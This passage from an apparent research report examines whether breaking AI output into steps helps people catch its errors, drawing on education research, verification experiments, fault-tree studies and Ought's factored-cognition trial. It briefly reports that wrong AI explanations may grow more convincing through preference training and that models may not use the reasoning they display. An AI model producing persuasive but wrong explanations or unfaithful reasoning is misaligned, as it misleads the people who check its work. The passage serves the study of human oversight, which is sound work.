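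Task difficulty can also shift the level of expertise at which support stops helping. In a 2006 study that Kalyuga cites, Lee and colleagues added pictures, such as a burner to represent temperature, to a simulation of how gases behave. When the simulation involved two variables at a time, the pictures helped students who knew little science but not those who knew more. When it involved three, they helped both groups. A professional who finds a decomposition of routine code unnecessary might well want one for a long proof.

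### Learning from wrong solutions

Nearly all of this research used correct materials. The education studies closest to verification use erroneous examples, which are solutions that contain a deliberate mistake, for students to study. A teacher could use the four-subgoal rainfall program this way by asking students why its average for the input 4, −1, 8, 99999 is wrong.

Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem solving. The overall benefit was statistically significant but small (g = 0.136), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Students learned more from the errors when they also got an explanation of what was wrong or a prompt to explain it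 themselves, so seeing a flawed solution apparently doesn't teach people much on its own.

Prior knowledge also seems to affect the benefit. According to the University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a review of 40 studies by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) found that the benefit depended strongly on how much the learner already knew, as well as on the help available and the complexity of the task. The university advises its teachers to avoid overwhelming novices and to introduce more error analysis as students gain expertise. That fits the schema account, since a student with no idea of the right solution has nothing to compare the wrong one with.

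These exercises are still much easier than verification in one respect, because a prompt such as "Why is this step wrong?" reveals that there is an error and where it is. A verifier starts with neither fact, and if the error is a missing part, there is no wrong step to find. The studies also measure learning rather than error-finding.

### Predictions for novice and expert verifiers

The schema account leads to the following predictions about checking. They are extrapolations from research on learning, not findings.

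| | Correct decomposition | Decomposition with a missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Novice verifier | Large gain in understanding, and more step errors caught | Rarely notices the gap |
| Expert verifier | Little gain, and possibly some lost time | Has a structure of their own that may expose the gap |

The prediction about experts depends on an experiment with Shakespeare's plays. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes the experiment, in which Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler gave readers extracts either in the original text alone or with a modern English translation and explanatory notes after each line. The notes helped novices understand the extracts. Shakespeare experts did better without the notes and found the annotated version more demanding, because they couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations.

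That checking distracted the experts from the play in a comprehension test, but checking is a verifier's job. The habit that makes supplied structure inefficient for an expert learner could therefore make an expert verifier more likely to catch a structural error. The Shakespeare experiment didn't test whether the experts would have noticed an error in the notes.

Novices being the least likely to notice a missing part also doesn't mean that a bad decomposition harms them the most. Suppose a decomposition raises a verifier's catch rate for step errors by g and lowers it for structural errors by h. If a fraction r of the wrong outputs have structural errors and the rest have step errors, the overall catch rate changes by

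(1 − r)g − rh,

which is positive when r < g/(g + h).

For a novice, h is small because they would have missed nearly every structural error anyway. With made-up values of g = 0.30 and h = 0.05, the decomposition helps unless more than about 86% of the errors are structural. Someone with more knowledge may know enough to think of the missing case alone, but not enough to notice its absence when reading another person's plan. If g = 0.15 and h = 0.30 for that person, the decomposition lowers the catch rate once more than a third of the errors are structural. The decomposition may therefore do the most harm to people with intermediate knowledge. The education studies can't test this because they mostly compare only two levels of expertise.

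An expert's own structure can have the same gap as the AI's. A programmer who compares the four rainfall subgoals with the standard averaging program, which also lacks a test for negative values, will find a perfect match and may accept the program. Kalyuga describes a general tendency to rely on a well-established but wrong schema because it takes less effort than working out a better one. Knowledge of the particular task, such as experience with faulty rain gauges, protects the verifier, but a skilled programmer doesn't necessarily have it.

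### Studies of people checking AI output

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) is one of a few studies that compare novices and experts who use AI advice. Experienced tutors and paid online participants without tutoring experience used AI suggestions to judge tutors' responses to students. The novices followed the AI more often. Because the suggestions were usually right, this made them more accurate overall, but they also accepted more of the wrong ones. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. Both patterns fit the predictions, but the two groups probably differ in more than knowledge, and the AI gave a written explanation or highlighted text rather than breaking the task into parts.

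The study also found that written explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. If decompositions have a similar effect, some of the novices' predicted gain will come from agreeing with a system that is usually correct, and they could catch a smaller share of errors even as their accuracy rises.

Experts often miss errors. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts how far they agreed with an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. In 77% of comparisons between a wrong rating and a correct one, the experts agreed less with the wrong one (guessing would give 50%). But they detected only 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, which is consistent with comparing a supplied judgement with their own instead of adopting it. The experts in *AI,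 Take the Wheel* (2026), who answered competitive quiz questions with an AI teammate, were likewise more inclined to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7%. Neither result compares experts with novices.

Other studies tested only novices. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared kinds of supporting information for judging whether AI output is true. Its participants were members of the public, and its materials were short science articles. The researchers suspect that professional data curators would be less willing to accept the AI's explanations, but leave testing this to future work.

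Testing these predictions would require giving novices and experts the same AI output with a correct decomposition, a faulty one and none at all, and none of these studies did that. In practice, the two groups may also start from different kinds of decomposition. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke tasks down themselves, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often delegated the task, copied the output and reviewed it superficially. If this pattern is common, novices are more likely than experts to rely on the AI's own decomposition and less able to see what it leaves out.

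## When visible steps help people find errors

Even a verifier who relies entirely on an AI system's decomposition can use it to catch some errors. But in experiments where people check work in steps, the steps don't reliably help them catch more errors, even when they find the checking easier.

### How steps can expose an error

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, use a school maths problem about a bathroom floor with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The task is to find the area in square feet. Suppose an AI system answers 600 and gives four steps:

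1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. The area is 60 × 120 = 7,200 square inches.
4. A foot is 12 inches, so the area is 7,200/12 = 600 square feet.

The last step is wrong because a square foot contains 12 × 12 = 144 square inches. The correct area is 7,200/144 = 50 square feet.

Each step is small enough to check on its own against its source. For example, a verifier can compare step 1 with the width in the problem. The intermediate values also allow checks that the final answer alone doesn't. Someone who sees that the floor is 60 inches by 120 inches may realise that this is 5 feet by 10 feet, so the area can't be 600 square feet.

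The steps also show which results depend on which. If the width were wrong, the verifier would have to redo steps 3 and 4 but could keep the length. The verifier can also point to the step that contains the error. If told "Step 4 should divide by 144," the AI system or a colleague can fix that step without going through the whole calculation again, as they would have to if told only "600 looks too big."

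These benefits depend on the steps exposing something useful. In the data-analysis study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, the AI-written code sometimes went straight to the final result or overwrote a variable a participant wanted to inspect. One participant in this position said, "I guess I would need to trust in this case." Another added a step to the plan just to print extra columns for checking.

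### Finding the faulty step in a maths solution

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the way an AI system displays its steps affects how well people find errors. They gave each of 125 undergraduates at two American universities ten solutions to school maths problems. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, name the faulty step. One group read ordinary step-by-step text. The other groups used interactive displays that presented the same reasoning as text shown one step at a time, program-like code, or a graph linking each value to the values calculated from it.

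| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive displays beat ordinary text by a statistically significant margin on both measures of accuracy. The three didn't differ significantly in how many solutions people judged correctly, and no two formats differed significantly in how long people took.

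Nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything without reading it would have scored 90% in the first column of results, higher than any of the groups. The second column is more informative because students also had to name the faulty step, out of the four to seven in each solution. The improvement from 66% to 85% is large, but each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment barely tested false alarms.

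The study also can't show that steps are better than no steps, because all four groups had them. The interactive displays also kept the problem next to the solution, summarised its key numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. These features make it easier to compare a step with its source, and they might work just as well on a printed page. Revealing one step at a time may not be essential either, since the program-like display did about as well without it.

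Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, fault location and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures. The comparisons between pairs of displays have separate values, so the main finding doesn't depend on the repeated result.

A later study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), suggests that putting an explanation into numbered steps does little by itself. The researchers had a language model rewrite the explanations that came with AI answers, without changing the answers, and measured how well judges, mostly other language models, could tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Within each group, it gives equal weight to answers that are easy to judge without an explanation and answers that are hard to judge without one. A judge who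 accepts every answer scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

On GSM8K, the set of school problems that Zhou and colleagues also used, rewriting the explanations as numbered steps lowered the score for all three models that had produced them, by 0.017 to 0.047. On harder competition problems, the effects were small and mixed. Adding new information worked better: when the rewriting model first compared a solution with alternative solutions to the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, scores rose for all three models on both sets of problems, by 0.024 to 0.083.

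Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates on the competition problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. That difference is too small to mean much with so few people. But the students could evidently check most of the answers without help, so they had little to gain from someone else's steps, which fits the research on expertise reversal. The same may be true of the earlier experiment, which had no group that saw only the answers. Undergraduates can usually solve school maths problems themselves, so they might have judged the answers quite well without any steps.

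### Easier checking and better checking

Checking becomes easier when it takes less time or effort. It becomes better when people reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones, or reject fewer correct outputs without accepting more wrong ones. A tool can make checking easier without making it better, and the data-analysis study may be an example.

The 18 participants, who all used Python regularly, did two tasks with each of three tools. The stepwise tool split the analysis into subgoals and wrote the code for each one before moving on to the next. The phasewise tool divided the whole task into assumptions about the data, a plan and the code. The third tool was a chat system that listed its assumptions and immediately tried to solve the whole task. Kazemitabaar and colleagues chose the tasks and altered the data so that all three tools failed in all ten trial runs. The participants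 knew their job was to find the mistakes.

Participants rated verification as easier with both decomposition tools than with the chat tool. But in 31 of the 108 attempts, they said they had finished when the result still contained a mistake, and the researcher had to give them a hint. They needed 13 hints with the chat tool, 10 with the phasewise tool and 8 with the stepwise tool. The trend favours decomposition, but differences of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Completion times did not differ significantly either, though they are unreliable because the participants were thinking aloud as they worked.

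The study was small enough to miss a real benefit. Judging by the hint counts, participants approved prematurely in about 36% of the 36 attempts with chat and 22% of the 36 with the stepwise tool. That reduction, if real, would be well worth having.

Some participants' comments suggest why making checking easier might not make it more reliable. Several found that smaller steps made them think about unusual cases and helped them see where something had gone wrong. But one felt less need to validate the result after inspecting every step, which is reasonable only if the steps together complete the whole task. Four others disliked the stepwise tool because it didn't show them what was coming next. A verifier who sees one step at a time can check each step, but can't tell whether the steps will answer the original question until the last one appears. The phasewise tool showed the whole plan in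 advance, but participants reported significantly more information overload with it than with chat.

### More false alarms, or fewer

Every task in the data-analysis study began with a wrong result, so the study couldn't measure how often people reject correct work. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mistake. Its 233 online participants judged ten factual claims using Wikipedia extracts and AI advice, which was correct for seven of the claims.

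GPT-3.5 had split each claim into three parts, and a smaller model, flan-t5-xl, had judged each part. For example, GPT-3.5 split one claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services into the claims that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. The original claim is true only if all three parts are true.

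Participants first made their own judgement, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. One group judged each claim as a whole and saw only the AI's final verdict. A second group also judged each claim as a whole, but saw the three parts and the AI's answer to each along with the verdict. A third judged each part themselves before seeing the same advice as the second, and a fourth did this and also rated how useful each document was. The last two columns of the table are averages calculated from the results He and colleagues report for each claim.

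| How participants checked | Overall accuracy | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, final verdict only | 71% | 34% | 14% |
| Whole claim, with the AI's steps | 67% | 24% | 14% |
| Each part in turn | 66% | 34% | 20% |
| Each part, plus document ratings | 62% | 32% | 26% |

People who saw the AI's steps without judging them rejected less of its wrong advice than people who saw only its verdict. When they had started with the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 47% of the time on average, compared with 73% in the verdict-only group. People who judged each step themselves rejected wrong advice as often as they would have without seeing any steps, but they also rejected more correct advice. Adding the document ratings made the task more mentally demanding and lowered accuracy further.

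He and colleagues conclude that checking in steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. That conclusion depends heavily on one claim about a moth, where 25.8% of those who checked each part rejected the wrong advice, compared with 9.3% of those who saw only the verdict. The difference was slight for a claim about a group of emigrants (62.9% against 59.3%), and for one about a hotel company, those who checked each part rejected the wrong advice less often (14.5% against 33.3%). The AI had judged two of the three parts wrongly in the hotel claim and only one in each of the others. Perhaps a single bad step is easier to notice among good ones, but three claims are far too few to establish that.

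The false alarms have a clearer explanation in at least one case. For a true claim about a Wampanoag chief, the documents didn't contain enough evidence to verify one of its three parts. Half of the people who checked each part rejected the claim, compared with about a fifth of those who saw only the verdict. These rejections count as mistakes in the experiment, but those people may have noticed the gap in the evidence. An organisation that wants to publish only well-supported claims might prefer them as checkers to the people who accepted the claim.

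There is also a simple mathematical reason why more steps can mean more false alarms. Suppose a verifier wrongly objects to a correct step with probability f, independently for each step, and rejects any output that has at least one objection. The probability that they reject a completely correct output with n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 5%, this comes to 14% for three steps and 40% for ten. A careful verifier will look again before rejecting the whole output, which lowers these figures but uses up some of the time the steps were supposed to save.

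Checking in parts works best for people who can judge the parts accurately. Among those who checked each part, the half who judged the parts more accurately got 70% of the claims right, and the other half got 58%. The more accurate half may simply have been better at checking facts, and even they got no more claims right than the average person who saw only the verdict.

Dividing the work can also reduce false alarms, if it makes each part easier to understand. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 professional developers and students to review a change to a small arcade game written in Java. The change covered about 100 lines in seven files. It gave one enemy new behaviour and moved code shared by all the enemies into one place. Half of the reviewers saw these two parts as a single change, and the other half saw them as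 separate changes. The researchers had planted three functional defects, so each group of 14 could make up to 42 correct detections in total.

The reviewers of the single change found 20 defects and the reviewers of the split change found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Splitting the change does seem to have reduced false alarms, since the first group raised six and the second raised only one (p = 0.03). It made no measurable difference to how well people understood the change's purpose, and the typical review took 13 or 14 minutes either way.

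Screen recordings show that reviewers of the split change more often opened related files before they reached a judgement, which may explain the result. One reviewer of the single change wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method, a mistake that checking the other classes' files could have prevented. Still, the result rests on seven comments, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. They also cite a 2015 study by Tao and Kim in which students completed review tasks better when changes were split, so the lack of any effect on defects may not hold elsewhere.

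The two experiments may have had opposite results on false alarms because they divided the work differently. Splitting a factual claim gave people three verdicts to reach instead of one, and a mistake about any of them could lead them to reject the whole claim. Splitting the code change separated two unrelated jobs, so reviewers no longer had to work out which lines belonged to which job. The second kind of decomposition seems more likely to help, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

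### Which step depends on which

Steps are also supposed to show the verifier how one result leads to another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) found that people are very bad at recognising these connections in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. To identify the connections, the researchers deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as depending on the deleted one.

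Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had this effect. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On half of the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

An example shows why the task is so hard. In a problem where James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the model generates a sentence stating that each sprint is 60 metres. The earlier sentence that mattered for this one was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the more obvious source, a sentence that restates the problem and includes the 60 metres, made no difference, presumably because the figure was still in the problem itself.

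So the experiment measured what influenced the model's next sentence, not what that sentence logically depends on. A verifier who only wants to know whether an answer is right can mostly ignore the influence. If every step of the corrected bathroom calculation follows from the problem and the earlier steps, the area is 50 square feet, however the model arrived at it.

The difference matters when a verifier corrects a step and expects everything that appears to depend on it to change as well, because the model may not be using that step. Kazemitabaar and colleagues saw something similar in their own tools, where participants sometimes edited an assumption and the model apparently did not use the edit when it wrote the code. A verifier who corrects one step therefore has to check the later ones again, including those that should have changed automatically.

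A verifier deciding whether to trust the model next time also needs to know whether it really uses the method it displays, because a sound method is a good reason to expect sound answers to similar problems only if the model uses it. The graph display doesn't show this, even though it draws the connections explicitly. A language model built the graph from an existing solution, so the lines show how the numbers fit together, not how a model found them.

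In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% of the time about Qwen-3 32B. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that the wrong sentences looked more relevant than the right one. However, both models had solved all the problems correctly, and nobody had to look for a mistake. The experiment shows that readers misunderstand how these models use their own text, but it doesn't measure how many errors they miss as a result.

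### What kinds of error people had to find

Whether any of these results apply to structural errors depends on what was wrong with the work that people checked.

| Study | AI models and release dates | Errors in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Nine planted types, mostly step errors such as wrong calculations or units, but including missing steps |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | Mostly structural: omitted data cleaning and hidden assumptions |
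| He and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and flan-t5-xl (both 2022) | Wrong answers to individual parts, with every decomposition correct |
| di Biase and colleagues | None | Three planted defects in the code, with a sensible split |
| Levy and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B (both 2025) | None |

The largest improvement, seen with the interactive maths displays, was therefore mainly on step errors. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays for missing steps or any other single type of error. Each student saw only one solution with a missing step, or about 31 per display, so the study could have detected only a very large difference.

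He and colleagues deliberately excluded structural errors. They sampled 40 claims, kept the 15 for which GPT-3.5 had produced a correct decomposition, and chose their ten from those. This was a sensible way to study how people judge individual steps, but ordinary users don't have a researcher to remove the bad decompositions first. GPT-3.5 probably produced quite a few of them, since 25 of the 40 claims were dropped.

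All of these models are also well behind current ones, which make fewer mistakes. The mistakes that remain may be harder to find. Zhu and colleagues found that judges had more trouble spotting wrong answers from more accurate models, even with an explanation to read. They suspect that training on human preferences makes wrong explanations more convincing. Part of the reason could also be that better models get only the harder questions wrong. People who check a current model's output may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors than people did in these experiments.

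The data-analysis study is the only one in which most of the errors were structural, and it found no significant reduction in the number of mistakes people overlooked. One of its tasks was to list the 20 most popular Korean dramas with exactly one genre. The AI failed to exclude dramas with "Unknown" in the genre column, so it counted a missing genre as a genre. One participant noticed this easily with the phasewise tool, because the tool displayed a summary of the values in each column next to its assumptions. Without that summary, the participant could have checked every step of the plan and still had no reason to think about unknown genres.

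## Missing parts and wrong splits: why structural errors go unnoticed

The participant who noticed the "Unknown" genre happened to have a summary of the data on screen. A verifier usually has to think of the missing part without such a hint. Psychologists began studying a similar problem in the 1970s by asking people why a car might not start. Their experiments measure how much weight people give to whatever is missing from a list, though they concern judgement rather than checking.

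### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use fault trees to assess risks such as a nuclear accident, and the results depend on the tree including all the important branches. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on this in 1978, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives its main results.

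One group of students saw a tree with six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that lacked three of the six named causes. Everyone then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch on their tree. All the groups' instructions said that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

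The students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. The students whose tree lacked the first three categories should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0% there.

| Group and missing causes | Correct transfer to "other" | Missing causes ignored | Actual answer |
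|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 9.7% | 21.5% |

The third column, calculated from the published averages, shows the answer people would reach if they completely forgot the missing causes and scaled up the remaining ones to fill 100%. The first group of students came very close to doing that. Their average answer for the battery's share was also the same as complete forgetting would produce, 43.2%.

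Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about a third of the missing branches' share to "other", while the students who saw the same tree moved about 4%. But only 29 mechanics took part, split between the full and the shortened tree, and those who saw the shortened tree still gave the missing causes and "other" less than half the share they should have.

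The "correct" figures come from other people's estimates, not from repair records. The full tree may have led people to overestimate unusual causes by mentioning them, in which case the shortened tree could have produced the more accurate answers. The experiment shows only that the two sets of answers can't both be right. That is still a problem for verifiers, because where they expect to find errors will depend on how somebody else drew up the list.

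In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from any cause to be less likely. An incomplete list can therefore make the whole system look safer. To see how this could affect a verifier, suppose that a fraction w of an AI system's programs each contain one fault, and that a fraction q of those faults lie outside the listed parts. If the verifier checks all the listed parts perfectly and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the program is faulty is

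wq / (1 − w + wq).

With w = 0.30 and q = 0.468, this is about 17%. A verifier who thinks q is 0.14, as the students did for cars, will put it at about 6% and be far too confident in the result, even though their checking was flawless.

### Why the missing causes get too little weight

Dubé-Rioux and Russo replicated the effect with managers in 1988, so it isn't limited to students and cars. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) then tested three explanations for it.

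One explanation is availability. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and a list makes its own entries easy to think of. Another is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A corroded battery cable could reasonably count under either the battery or the starting system. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, the cable goes under the battery, and the battery's larger share isn't really a mistake. The last is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

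Russo and Kolzow gave people cover stories of varying credibility for the fault tree. They separately observed how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it. People had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should look like, but credibility explained none of the bias.

This result makes a simple disclaimer look less promising. A warning that the list might be incomplete should help if people neglected missing causes because they trusted the list's author. The original instructions contained such a warning, and people still gave "all other problems" far too little weight. But people may trust an AI system differently from a psychologist's diagram, so credibility could matter more when they check AI output.

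*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) argues that the earlier explanations can't fully account for how much people's estimates depend on the categories they see. It proposes that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know, which would be a form of anchoring.

On the seven-branch tree, equal shares would give each branch 14.3%, so three named causes plus "other" would start with a total of 57.1%. On the four-branch tree, "other" covers the same causes alone and would start with 25%. If people's answers were a weighted average of equal shares and their real beliefs, their answers on the two trees would differ by at most 32.1 points, and by that much only if they ignored their beliefs altogether. The students' answers differed by 32.8 and 38.4 points, even though they clearly didn't treat all the branches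 as equally likely. Anchoring on equal shares therefore can't explain the whole effect in the car study either, and forgetting probably contributed.

If people tend to start by suspecting every step equally, a decomposition could mislead a verifier even when it leaves nothing out. For example, if a plan has five steps for formatting a report and one for cleaning the data, the verifier would expect most of the errors to be in the formatting, although bad data can do much more damage.

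The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, which fits the mechanics' slightly better performance, so subject knowledge seems to offer some protection. But expertise in the method of judgement doesn't remove the bias, which also affected leading decision analysts, whose work involves eliciting probabilities from other people.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Estimating where faults lie is different from checking a particular piece of work. A 2020 experiment by Ought, a research organisation, comes closer to such checking. It tested factored cognition, which means splitting a task among people or models who each see only a small part. Participants judged claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews without reading the reviews.

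For each review, an "expert" (someone who had read the whole text) wrote a claim that they considered clearly true or clearly false, with at least 90% confidence. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using several subclaims and supporting quotes for each. A second expert chose quotes that might undermine each step.

Each judge saw only one step of the case at a time. For some steps, the judge read a subclaim and its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. For others, the judge read the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. The first task is close to checking the parts, and the second is close to checking the structure. Ought therefore asked judges about the structure directly instead of relying on them to think of checking it.

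At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The main analysis covered 49 of these "claim trees", 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. In their full form (depth 2), the trees together had 207 steps, which received 1,552 judgements. Ought also tested each claim alone (depth 0) and with quotes but no subclaims (depth 1).

| What the judges saw | Precision: accepted claims that were true | Recall: true claims accepted | Accuracy: all claims judged correctly | Catch rate: false claims rejected |
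|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Claim and quotes (depth 1) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes (depth 2) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The catch rates, calculated from Ought's counts, are high, but the method also rejected many true claims. At depth 2, it rejected 24 of the 25 false claims and 14 of the 24 true ones. The perfect precision at depth 0 is uninformative because the method accepted only two claims. Ought did not find a reliable difference between depths 1 and 2.

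Ought also chose the rules for combining the judgements after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. At depth 2, the best rule essentially took the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step and failed the step unless that estimate was above 23%. One sceptical judge could therefore cause a claim to be rejected. This may be sensible when accepting a false claim would do serious harm, but the rule would probably do worse on new claims because Ought chose it to fit these ones.

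Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the choice of rule made a large difference. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the expert thought the statement was false. To examine the mistakes more closely, Ought used a more moderate rule that required the 25th percentile of the estimates for each step to be above 50%. This rule accepted nine of the 25 false claims and rejected half of the true ones.

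In eight of those nine cases, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence. One false claim held that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. In simplified form, the four subclaims were:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
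3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of the subclaims establishes that the reviewer was excited about the politics, but a reader easily connects the two because the subclaims mention politics three times and excitement once. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. A judge could accept all four subclaims and still have no good reason to accept the main claim, and the structure question was about that inference.

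The second expert could have explained this in one sentence, but the rules allowed only quotes from the review. Although a quote can contradict a subclaim, it can't show that four subclaims lack a connection, because that gap is in the argument rather than in the review. The reviewer had no reason to write "my excitement has nothing to do with the politics", so the expert had nothing to quote. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words, but didn't test this.

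Short quotes also failed when the evidence against a claim was spread throughout the review. Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Several details in the review, including one character's college degree, made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short passage contained all of those details. In Ought's notation, a false claim S could have a probability above 0.6 given the quote q, which was all the judge of that step had, but below 0.1 given q and the full text t.

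The same problem caused some false alarms. One review described a woman who suffers a series of small cruelties until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole made the film sound good, but no single sentence did, so an expert who had to support a true claim with short quotes had little to offer. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the 12 false alarms, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight.

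The eight cases of overlooked evidence don't reliably measure how often people miss gaps. Seven of them also involved steps that Ought considered too complex, so the judges might have done better with simpler ones. People wrote all the claims and arguments, and half of the arguments were deliberately written to support something false. Nobody judged a whole claim tree at once, so the experiment can't show whether judging in steps was better or worse than reading the full argument. It does show that people can miss a gap even when their only task is to decide whether the parts support the whole.

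### Correct lookups and the wrong grandmother

In the China example, four plausible subclaims hid the faulty connection. A wrong split is easier to see if the verifier looks at the questions as well as the answers. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a wrong split in a search system where a main model breaks a question into smaller ones, other models look up the answers, and another writes the final reply.

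The system had to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main model, it looked up Hugh's father, Alexander Montgomerie, and then Alexander's mother, Margaret Montgomerie, which was the right answer. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it looked up Hugh's mother, Anne Livingstone, and then Anne's parents, and answered Helenor Hay.

Every lookup in the second version was accurate, including the one that named Anne Livingstone as Hugh's mother, so a verifier who compares each answer with its source will find no mistake. But the system needed mother(father(Hugh)) and started with mother(Hugh), so even careful later lookups could produce the right person only by accident.

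A verifier can notice this error in a few seconds by comparing the word "mother" in the first lookup with "paternal" in the question. The missing step in the rainfall program leaves no such clue, since none of the four labels contains a wrong word. But a verifier who treats the list of lookups as the task won't compare it with the question. Cai and colleagues tested only models, so they don't report how many people would have caught the switch.

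They do provide some evidence that the split matters more than the lookups in this kind of system. On 3,869 questions, they first kept the smallest model for the lookups and gave the main role to increasingly capable models. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 27.9% to 39.2%. They then kept the best main model and upgraded the lookup model, which raised the share only to 41.8%.

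The comparison slightly understates the effect of better lookups, because the second test began with a strong main model. Other results from the same study suggest a somewhat larger effect in the middle of the range. With Qwen3-14B as the main model, replacing the smallest lookup model with a second Qwen3-14B raised the share by 4.3 points. The main model also decides when to stop searching and how to follow up on earlier results, so its advantage doesn't come only from splitting the question well. Even so, a verifier who only confirms lookups is probably checking the part of the system where better performance makes less difference.

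### Four ways to split a claim badly

The search system had to divide a question. Automated fact-checkers have a similar problem with statements, which they often split into subclaims and check separately. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases where a system judged a whole text correctly but went wrong after splitting it. They found four types of error:

| Error | What goes wrong |
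|---|---|
| Omission | The subclaims leave out a key detail or the relationship between two parts of the text |
| Ambiguity | A subclaim contains a vague reference, such as "his" or "this event", that makes no sense alone |
| Over-decomposition | The subclaims repeat one another or break a simple fact into too many pieces |
| Altered meaning | A subclaim adds, invents or contradicts something |

Omitted relationships are especially easy to miss. Suppose an article claims that a bridge closed because of a flood, and a fact-checker splits this into "the bridge closed" and "there was a flood". Both subclaims can be true even if the bridge closed for repairs a month before the flood, because neither includes the claim that the flood caused the closure.

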